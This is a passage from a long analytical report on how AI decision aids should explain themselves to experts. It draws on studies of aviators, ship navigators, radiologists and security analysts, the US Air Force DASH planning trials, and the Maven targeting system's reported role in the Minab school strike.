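| Monitoring the lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |

(The researchers reversed the last three scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. The table restores the usual direction.)

Comprehension was higher with the opaque display (about 0.78 versus 0.70), but projection was much lower (about 0.29 versus 0.63). The drop in projection was the display's largest effect on any measure of awareness.

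The workload result has a similar problem. Aviators rated their workload about the same with either display. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and monitoring the lights differed significantly. Vogl and his co-authors write that transparency made both worse, but their table shows that both were better with the transparent display.

The p-values of .002 and .005 come from tests that combined ten measures each. Such a test can show that two displays had different effects, but not which was better. A reversed sign or a swapped label might explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the study is weak evidence that showing reasons raises workload.

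The study is better evidence for letting the expert decide when to hand over a task. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, a much larger gap than the display produced, and the aviators also did better on the radio task when handoffs were voluntary. Some of the comprehension gap may be trivial, though, because one of the questions was which tasks the software had automated, and someone who pressed the switch would remember that more easily.

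The experiment did not test the advice to explain on demand, because the panel was either shown for the whole session or left out. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that real displays can show intermediate amounts of explanation, and that a larger sample and a more realistic simulator would give firmer results.

### When judging the output is the job

Even if its figures were consistent, the aviator study would provide little evidence about data analysis. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe an earlier version of the software and point out that non-pilots can easily understand and perform its tasks, so the test hardly drew on the aviators' expertise. The software also gave them no findings to check. Its panel explained when the software would take over a task, so reading the panel took time away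 from their work, whereas an analyst's work is to judge the output.

A study of ship's officers comes closer to that situation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the display of a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. The study used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four versions of the display, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

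More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and plans. Measuring workload alone would not have revealed this delay.

Complex traffic generally reduced the navigators' situation awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down, whichever display they had. But with more transparent displays, it no longer reduced their understanding of the system's reasoning. An explanation may therefore be most useful when the expert is already slowest, which forces a difficult trade-off between understanding and speed if a collision is a minute away. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about applying their results where time is critical.

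The navigators only had to interpret the display, so the study couldn't detect whether they would miss events elsewhere. The aviators had three other tasks whenever they looked at a display, but little to interpret. A real watch on a ship's bridge combines both demands, and neither experiment shows how people perform under that combination.

### A detail that people couldn't use

In the first of the US Army's RoboLeader experiments on convoy routes, people were less complacent when they could see the agent's reasons, but the benefit disappeared when they were also shown how old its information was. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) judged complacency largely by how often people accepted the agent's wrong suggestions.

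Both too little and too much explanation led people to accept wrong suggestions. People can't find fault with reasons they aren't shown, and they may give up and go along with a suggestion when its explanation includes details they can't interpret.

In the follow-up experiment, people also had information about the suggested route. Wright and colleagues infer from the results that giving operators more information about their task may offset some of the harm done by a confusing explanation. If so, designers can sometimes remedy over-explaining by adding context instead of cutting the explanation. For example, removing the age of a fog report would spare a distraction for someone who has nothing to compare it with, but it would hinder a meteorologist who could use it alongside the latest forecast.

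### What experts and trainees need

How long an explanation should be also depends on the reader's experience. Lee and colleagues interviewed workers including six physicians, two of them radiologists, who used software that suggested diagnoses or marked anomalies for them to judge. Experienced physicians wanted brief signals that quickly supported or challenged their own judgement, and extra detail slowed them down. Less experienced ones needed fuller reasons to learn how to work through a case.

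The software showed everyone the same thing. In response, a radiologist sketched one explanation for experts and another for trainees. An acute care physician recalled that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training. She learned to use them only after developing her judgement in other ways.

The experts wanted brief but specific explanations. The same radiologist would have liked the software to warn him when the thickness or angle of a scan's slices limited its ability to find a bleed. He could read such a warning in a few seconds and know what to check. A page of reasons for suspecting a bleed would take longer to read and might not mention the slices.

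These are the opinions of a few people, and the interviews didn't test whether shorter explanations led to better diagnoses. An expert may also dislike a detail that would have helped her catch her own mistake.

Lee and colleagues cite a warning that AI systems can improve immediate performance while weakening expertise over time. A radiologist who only confirms or rejects the software's findings gets less practice at reading scans unaided. Eventually she may be less able to notice when the software is wrong, and a brief signal will be less useful to her because she has to use her own judgement to fill in what it leaves out.

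The doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) argues that explanations should help experts keep and develop their skills. It describes a growing gap between newer experts, who understand AI but have less experience in their field, and older experts, who have more experience but understand AI less. Making explanations shorter or longer won't be enough to serve both groups. The newer expert may need the medical reasons behind a finding, while the older one needs to know that the software does badly on thick slices.

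Simkute proposes matching an explanation to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available, and adding techniques from cognitive psychology that get experts to engage and learn. The proposals draw on published research and workshops with interface designers, and Simkute illustrates them with imagined newsroom scenarios. The proposals are sensible, but they don't show that explanations can keep anyone's skills from fading. One simple precaution would be to separate learning from making the decision. A trainee could read a scan herself during the shift and go through the software's full reasons afterwards, when nobody is waiting for the result.

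### A line, then reasons, then sources

Layered disclosure tries to serve all these people with one design. The system shows a single line, the reader can open the reasons behind it, and from there she can open the sources behind the reasons. For a scan of the head, the layers might contain the following:

1. "Possible bleed on the left. Slices are thicker than in the training scans."
2. The part of the image that most affected the answer, the other findings the system considered, and how slice thickness affects its accuracy.
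3. The patient's earlier scans, the scanner settings and the version of the model.

An expert in a hurry could stop after the first layer, a trainee could read the second, and an investigator could examine the third. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggested, after their 2018 study, revealing a model's internal workings only when users ask for them.

Layered explanations, which let people choose how much to see, may save time, but there is little sign so far that they help people catch more errors. In 2025 experiments on planning for unmanned vehicles, Tatasciore and colleagues let some students select how much of the system's reasoning to display. These students used its advice no more accurately than students with a fixed level. In the experiment by Vered and her co-authors, choosing saved time but did not detectably improve accuracy. Experts might choose better than students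 did, because they know more about what could be wrong.

The first layer has to give the reader a reason to open the second. Suppose a radiologist receives 100 outputs in a day, of which 10 are wrong. Each output's line takes 5 seconds to read, and its reasons take a minute. She catches the error in half of the wrong outputs whose reasons she reads, and misses all the other errors. In the third row of this invented example, the line gives only the answer, and she opens the reasons for 10 outputs at random. In the fourth row, the line includes a caveat for 8 of the wrong outputs and 12 of the right ones, and she opens the reasons for those 20.

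| Design | Reading time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| She reads everything | 108 minutes | 5 |
| One line, nothing to open | 8 minutes | 0 |
| Layers, with only the answer in the line | 18 minutes | 0.5 |
| Layers, with the answer and any caveat in the line | 28 minutes | 4 |

An expert who reads a layered explanation with caveats catches four fifths of the errors that she would catch by reading everything, in about a quarter of the time. If the caveats are left out, a layered explanation is hardly better than a single line. So the first line should contain the fact most likely to change her mind, which usually isn't the best argument for the answer.

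Layered disclosure has the same problem as any rule for when to explain, because the software has to detect what might be wrong before it can write that line. She never rechecks the two wrong outputs that lack a caveat, and she may come to treat a line without one as safe. Adding more caveats wouldn't solve this, because if every scan from the hospital's older machine carried a warning about thick slices, she would probably stop opening the warnings within a week.

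When the data changes, all the layers should still describe the same moment. If she reads the line at 10:00 and opens the reasons at 10:05, she should see the reasons for the 10:00 output, with a notice if the output has changed since. Otherwise she may judge the 10:00 output by the reasons for a later one, or apply outdated reasons to a new situation, like the players who relied on the previous turn's moves.

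Layers work best for accountability, because a hospital can store all three without taking up any of the radiologist's time. But they can also shift blame unfairly onto the radiologist. After a missed bleed, the hospital could point out that the warning was only one click away. If its own records show that radiologists open the second layer for one output in ten, though, the designers had good reason to expect the warning to go unread there and should have put it in the first line.

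## Military planning and targeting, where time is short

The US armed forces use AI systems to write battle plans and help choose targets, and they value these systems largely for their speed. If reading an explanation uses up the time the system saved, staff will be tempted to skip it. A radiologist can often go back to an explanation after her shift, but military staff may not have that chance once a missile has been launched.

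### Battle plans in under a minute

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, DASH 3, six industry teams and one Air Force team brought planning tools to Las Vegas. The domain experts who used them were American, Canadian and British military operators.

The tools produced *courses of action*, which are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. A bomber, for example, might reach its target by several routes, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling and reconnaissance. The Air Force published these results through DVIDS, the US military's media service:

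| | Time to produce courses of action | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tools | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% (best result) |

The comparison favours the tools because it sets the best machine result against typical human performance. The Air Force describes the tools as up to 90% faster, which would mean they took nearly two minutes, so the figures may come from different tools or tasks.

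A bigger problem is that the Air Force doesn't say who judged the plans or by what standard. If the judges checked fuel, timing and routes, and the developers had built their tools to pass those same checks, the 97% figure could overstate how well the plans would work in a war. The figures also come from the organisation that ran the experiment. It planned another series for 2026, which would be more convincing if outside judges scored the plans without knowing who or what had written them.

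A viable plan may still need work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as about "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The results are therefore limited evidence of how well the tools would plan around a storm.

The Air Force account doesn't describe what reasons the operators saw, so we can't tell from DASH 3 whether explanations helped them. The account does suggest that they would have had time to read some. If a tool writes a plan in one minute and a person needs 19, an operator could spend ten minutes checking the tool's plan and still finish eight minutes sooner. An officer who plans air missions could check a lot in ten minutes, because she already knows how far a tanker can fly and what support a bomber needs.

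Commanders might prefer to spend those minutes on more plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, values the tools partly because they explore many options and keep them open. But more plans also mean more chances of a bad one. If 97% of plans are viable and failures are independent, the chance that a set of ten includes at least one that isn't viable is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The operator then needs to spot the bad plan, but the published results don't include how often operators rejected unviable plans or accepted viable ones. They do show that operators' trust rose as they gained experience with the tools. Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. That is encouraging, although plausible false details are the easiest to overlook.

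### What Maven combines and proposes

Palantir's Maven Smart System helps staff choose targets as well as plan operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for objects of interest. At the time, analysts typically watched such video for sixteen hours a day, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee.

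The current system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Its algorithms identify potential targets in satellite images and other intelligence. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, planners also used Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven to sort information and set priorities. *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a Georgia Tech article by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, classes Claude as decision support rather than a weapon because people make the final decisions.

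Each target passes through a sequence of assessments that the military calls the kill chain. This has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. A lawyer near the end of the chain probably depends a good deal on what Maven has put together.

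Stanley describes a single shared display, available to everyone from a forward operator to the President, that replaced slides, fragmented systems and as many as eight disconnected screens. He doesn't mention whether the display shows how old a target's classification is, who last confirmed it or what evidence contradicts it. Those details could matter more to someone reviewing a target than the number of data inputs.

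### What 86 seconds measures

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one strike roughly every 86 seconds. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, treats that interval as the time available for each targeting decision, but staff can examine many targets at the same time.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the two:

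average time per target = number of targets under review at once × average interval between completed reviews

If 50 reviewers each work on a different target, they have an average of 50 × 86.4 seconds, or 72 minutes, per target. The staffing figures below are hypothetical and based on people working in shifts around the clock.

| People who can do the same step in parallel | Average time each target can have at that step |
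|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |

So 86 seconds would be the right figure for a step that one person had to perform for every target on the same day. With 50 analysts and one approving commander, the analysts could spend over an hour on each target, but the commander would still have less than a minute and a half for each.

Staff can also review targets before a war starts. If 50 reviewers had spread the first 1,000 targets over five days, they could have spent six hours on each. The pace also fell later. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

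This arithmetic doesn't show that the review was adequate, because it gives the time staff could have had, not the time they spent. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. They also said that Maven condensed into several minutes much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets, which had taken hours in past conflicts. Stanley credits the software with cutting targeting timelines from days to seconds, which leaves a person little time to check anything, and with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours, which leaves time to check much more.

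### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Other reports give higher totals. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously about the Pentagon's internal inquiry, so that account could change when the Pentagon publishes its findings.

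The first reports appeared in March. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relays a New York Times account of a preliminary review. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had reportedly created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school's site was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. These reports pointed to an intelligence error about the site and didn't establish that Maven had proposed it as a target.

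Bloomberg went further in September, citing people involved in the investigation. They said the site was entered into Maven along with other potential targets, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. If this is right, the software helped put the school on the list, but the error was already in its data. Neither account suggests that Maven misidentified a school as a base from an image.

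Officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can meet its contract while its users rely on a check it doesn't perform.

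The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. The available evidence doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to reliance on AI and how much to the data, the haste or the cuts.

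The Pentagon has not published its findings. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate and promised to share the truth, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By September, officials were saying that the report had been all but complete for several months. In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources saying that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections. The causes had still not been named on 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) from 72news.ru, a Russian regional news site.

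In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

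### What the age and source of the data might have revealed

Press reports allow only a rough inference about what a reviewer could have learned from a different display. Nobody outside the inquiry has published what the screen showed.

An explanation of Maven's recommendation would probably not have helped. It might have been that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the plan prioritized the Guard's naval division. Those reasons could have matched the system's reasoning exactly, but they all depended on the wrong classification, so they would have made the target look more convincing.

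The age of the classification would have given a reviewer some reason for doubt. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. If the classification was older than those changes, a line such as "last confirmed more than nine years ago" (an invented example) would have let the reviewer see that. Age alone is weak evidence, since many military bases serve the same purpose for decades.

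Showing the classification beside a recent image would have worked much better. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A reviewer who saw that next to the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" would have had good reason to stop, even if she knew nothing about Maven's algorithms.

Knowing the source of the classification would have been of limited help. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The analyst's remarks never fed into the classification, so a reviewer who traced it to its source wouldn't have found them. Allied IMPACT's recorder has a similar gap, since it doesn't capture what happens outside its message hub. To find the remarks, the software would have had to search other databases for reports that contradicted the classification.

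Whether staff could have used such information in time depends on how many targets they would have had to check. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets have classifications more than five years old, newer images show construction at 30 of those 300, and checking a site takes ten minutes.

| Rule | Sites to check | Total time | Time for each of 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every old classification | 300 | 50 hours | 1 hour |
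| Check old classifications where images show construction | 30 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |

With these invented numbers, even the checks required by the broader rule can be done within a day. The narrower rule takes far less time, but it relies on software to detect the construction and would miss a barracks that became a clinic with no change to the outside. Either rule requires someone with the authority to hold a target back until the check is finished.

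Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. This is close to what Miller proposes, since the software looks for evidence against its own recommendation. The new check may also lead staff to treat any unflagged target as safe, as some apparently did when Maven had no such check. A display could reduce that risk by showing whether a target was "checked against an image from last week" or had "no recent image available".

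Dates and sources would also help when an AI system invents a fact. Three US senators have asked inspectors general to examine Minab and a second reported failure. In the second, the military reportedly aborted an operation after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that may have contained an AI hallucination. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure. If the second report is accurate, requiring every statement to link to its source could have exposed the problem quickly, because an invented statement has no genuine source. The classification at Minab presumably had a genuine source that was out of date.

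### The case for speed and the case for time to refuse

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, says AI gets threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds, where it used to take 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot should get that warning at once, without an explanation, because a delay could kill her if the threat is real, while a false alarm would only cause an unnecessary turn.

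Speed also mattered in the opening strikes because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which meant hitting many targets almost at once. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said AI helped compress work that took hours or days into seconds.

Officials also argue that the software makes decisions more consistent and that people still make them. Stanley argues that Maven amplifies human judgement because exhausted analysts no longer have to search large amounts of video and everyone works from the same information. Ohlund made a similar point about DASH, where the tools proposed plans and people made the final decision.

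Critics doubt that giving a person the final decision achieves much if that person can't realistically say no. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) records a congressional hearing on 16 September with five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. A reviewer without the time or means to challenge recommendations will approve the wrong ones along with the right ones, and the record will still show that a human decided.

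A consistent, shared display saves reviewers from arguing over whose map is right, but it can also make them more likely to all miss the same error, which supports the critics. Suppose five reviewers examine a target with an outdated classification, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the error. If they work independently, all five miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If they all look at the same classification on the same display, and either all notice or none do, they miss it 70% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would. Real reviewers would fall somewhere in between.

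The two sides disagree less once mobile targets are separated from fixed ones. A missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, so a long check could mean losing it. Because a building stays where it is, its deadline comes from the plan, and removing one doubtful site from a list of 1,000 would usually do the plan very little harm. The same software could therefore give staff a warning without explanation for the launcher and the full context for the building.

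The War on the Rocks article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. It proposes that a second AI system challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, so the commander receives the objections with the target. That would be faster than asking a person to reconstruct the first system's reasoning, but if both systems use the same database, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. The article also warns that such software can determine which options a commander sees, and an explanation of the listed targets won't help her notice what the list leaves out.

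### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's main directive on human control calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum review time and leaves open what counts as appropriate. Federal law is even less strict. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the congressional armed services committees in June that the law doesn't clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from selecting and attacking people without real human control.

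It is unclear how firmly the directive still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) describes a January Pentagon memo that "apparently" removed the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise such judgement. The June letter still treats the directive as current policy. Both groups campaign for tighter rules, and Human Rights Watch's wording is tentative, so the requirement may have survived.

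Even in its strongest form, the rule would have limited effect on a system like Maven. Human Rights Watch describes it as a requirement about autonomous weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets for people to approve. A commander who approves a target has exercised some judgement, even if she could not see that its classification was years out of date.

Congress is considering changes but has not enacted them. Senators introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines this year's proposals for safeguards. The House defence bill would separately require the Pentagon to give its final Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it.

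In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a traceability principle, under which its AI should have data sources and methods that staff can audit. The principle covers how the department develops and deploys AI, but it doesn't require a display to show a reviewer the date of each source. An audit can also happen long after a strike. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. To do the same for a target that Maven recommended, investigators would need a copy of the reviewer's screen at the moment of approval, so they could see which source dates it showed and whether any were missing.

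## Intelligence, security and data analysis, where the expert must check the output

Many analysts have more time than staff who choose military targets. Someone assessing whether a foreign state is interfering in an election may have several days, long enough to read an explanation, trace it to its sources and argue about it with a colleague. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) suggests that explanations may directly affect decisions when people have this much time.

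Even in a few days, the analyst can't read millions of messages, so although she can check what the system shows her, she can't easily check what it left out.

### Filtering reports and supporting an assessment

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, consulted people involved in intelligence work for its 2022 report on human-machine teaming. The report found that machine learning could help analysts most with sorting and prioritising large amounts of data. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, it recommended fitting explanations to the reader, because data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. Technical explanations at the time tended to be mathematical.

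CREST's *A Sea Change for Intelligence Analysis* describes a filter of this kind. The software predicts each report's risk level and lists the results in a table. Analysts can start with the reports rated high-risk and may deliberately leave those rated low-risk unread. The designers biased the software towards false alarms so that it would be less likely to rate a critical report as low-risk.

An explanation of a high score doesn't add much here, because the analyst will read the report anyway. The low scores are harder for her to check. Suppose the filter receives 10,000 reports a day and passes 200 to her. She reads 100 of the other 9,800 at random and finds nothing important. If 3% of the rejected reports were important, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so she can't confidently rule out nearly 300 missed reports a day.

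A better test uses reports that she already knows were important. If she puts 60 of them through the filter and it keeps them all, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar reports. But that estimate applies only to similar reports, and next year's threat may not resemble last year's. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a later CETaS report, compares this danger to repeatedly searching the same haystack for a needle while ignoring the rest of the field.

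Their study mainly covered a later stage, when an AI output supports an assessment that goes to ministers and senior officials. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. They also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials had to make decisions using outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

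The officials questioned the AI outputs much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted the system more to identify events than to determine causes. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret and wanted other evidence that people could follow.

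Only a minority asked for more technical detail, such as how the developers had trained and tested the model. These participants led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official who admitted knowing very little about AI did not feel confident enough to decide. Most of the group seem to have wanted assurance and corroboration more than an explanation of how the model worked.

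The exercise was a single event, and the officials knew researchers were watching. It took place in January 2024, and Hughes and her co-authors expected decision-makers to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. But the difference between the two stages probably doesn't depend on familiarity. A filter's mistake can waste a few minutes of the analyst's time on a useless report or hide a report she needed. When she uses an output in an assessment, it becomes part of her argument, so she has to know what supports it.

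Hughes and colleagues propose that any official should be able to understand the final assessment, with technical annexes for those who ask. They also warn that if AI only helped to corroborate a source, describing the tool could distract the reader. One interviewee worried that details about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it more weight than other sources.

### What analytic standards require

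Intelligence services had rules for explaining a judgement long before they used language models. In 2004, Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements hadn't properly reflected the limits of the evidence. The UK's Common Analytical Standards now require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

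"Comprehensive" is an argument for using AI as well as for checking it. Hughes and colleagues reason that if a system can find connections people would miss, an analyst who refuses to use it fails to cover the available material. "Timely" conflicts with checking every output by hand, which could use up all the time the system saved. An interviewee in the CETaS study wanted a language model to cite its sources accurately, so that analysts could verify them and audit its output.

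The US standards are more specific about what a reader should be able to see. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) examines whether AI can meet two of them, which require analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements, and to analyse alternatives.

Suppose a model writes, "A state agency runs these 40 accounts from one office." The standards would have the analyst take this sentence apart:

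- The information is that all 40 accounts used the same internet address last week.
- The assumption is that a shared address means a shared office.
- The judgement is that the office belongs to a state agency.
- One alternative is that the accounts belong to unrelated customers of the same commercial VPN, which gives many users one address.

If the whole sentence linked to the internet records, which are genuine, she might think they supported all of it. Linking only the first part would show her that the model had supplied the rest. Checking which parts have a source is a stricter test than asking for the model's reasons, because a reason can itself be an assumption.

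#### Turning model scores into words

British analysts express likelihood with a standard scale, the Probability Yardstick, in which 25–35% is "unlikely", 40% to just under 50% is "a realistic possibility", and 55–75% is "likely or probable". Analysts rate their confidence in the analysis separately, so a judgement can be "likely" with low confidence if it depends on one poor source.

The analyst shouldn't simply write "likely" when a classifier gives a score of 0.74, even though the number looks as though it belongs on the scale. The score is based only on the data the model received, while her judgement should cover everything she knows. Her confidence rating also has to reflect how the model has performed.

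Hughes and colleagues suggest simplifying the technical measures in stages. Analysts would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which would influence the wording of the assessment. This spares ministers a lot of detail, but a single rating can hide a difference that matters to the decision. In the invented test below, two models each classify 1,000 suspicious accounts, half of them run by a foreign state.

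| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| State-run accounts flagged | 490 of 500 | 410 of 500 |
| Other accounts flagged | 90 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 98% |

If models A and B are equally consistent, they would receive the same rating. Model A is the better filter because it misses only 10 state-run accounts, while model B misses 90. Model B is safer for deciding which accounts to accuse publicly. The analyst would still have the underlying error rates, so she could prevent the mistake by mentioning which kind of error would change the decision.

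A chain of models makes uncertainty harder to summarise. For example, one model might translate a message, another identify the speaker and a third estimate the threat. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time. The third model might still report 90% confidence, because its confidence score doesn't account for errors in the translation.

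Even an accurate rating may not have the effect its designers expect. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States say it is still unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), or how it affects their trust and reliance.

Some questions lack a long record of similar cases from which to calculate a rating. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) lists scarce and inconsistent data and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders' decisions among the challenges for AI. According to the summary by SCSP, the US organisation that produced the report with CETaS, AI systems at that time still struggled to predict unforeseen crises reliably. An analyst can test a filter on last year's reports, but she has few past wars on which to test a forecast of the next one, so the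 forecast's assumptions are among the few things she can examine.

### What security analysts ask an assistant

Staff in a security operations centre (SOC) monitor an organisation's computers and networks and investigate alerts. They have less time per case than an intelligence analyst, but they can usually look up the records behind an alert. A field study of 45 SOC analysts collected their 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months and showed what they wanted from a language model.

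In a study described in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of analysts' queries to the model, the largest group, were about understanding, analysing and writing computer commands. Another 22% were about writing and editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises the same study as finding that analysts mostly used the model to make sense of the evidence and kept the decisions for themselves.

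So the explanations these analysts wanted were often about the data, not about why an AI system had reached a verdict. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar command on a laptop might ask a model what it does. If the answer is that the command downloads and runs a program, she can look for the download in the network log. That answer is easier to check than a claim that the command is "87% likely to be malicious".

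The analysts averaged about 69 queries each, or seven a month. If an analyst handled only 20 alerts on each of 210 working days, she would have asked about one question for every 61 alerts. Use varied, as some analysts kept using the model while 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. Even so, explanations given only on request would have been missing from most of their work.

The study took place in one organisation. According to the survey, usage figures don't directly measure the quality or accuracy of investigations. These figures also can't show whether the answers changed anyone's decision. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) measures decisions more directly, by comparing how well people detect phishing emails and network intrusions with and without a language model. That comparison can show whether the model helps, but not how much of any gain comes from explanations. A SOC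 could learn more from its own records if analysts marked each alert "close" or "escalate" before asking a question and again afterwards.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews and other qualitative work with 25 people in a wide range of security operations centre (SOC) roles. Most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was a central concern. These are opinions, but they come from domain experts who would have to deal with the mistakes.

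Summaries may be less safe than this division suggests. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* also describes another study, which tested language-model summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could take them less effort and were easier to read and more consistent.

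An analyst can catch a false statement in a summary by checking it against the log, but to find an omission she needs to know what should have been there. For example, a summary might correctly report that an attacker stole one employee's password but leave out that the password also opened the backup server, and nothing in the text would look wrong. A short list of required items, including every account and machine the attacker reached, would give her something to compare the summary with, which an explanation of how the model wrote it probably wouldn't.

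*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) concludes from earlier research that language models are most useful when they are part of an analyst's reasoning instead of replacing her judgement. The summary experiment fits this conclusion, since analysts who help write an account of an incident have more chances to notice omissions.

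### Checking an analysis that an AI system wrote

Language models now also write the code for an analysis, run it and describe the result. The person who asked for the analysis may know the subject well but be unable to read the code. She can check the data, the code or the description of the procedure, and each can reveal different mistakes.

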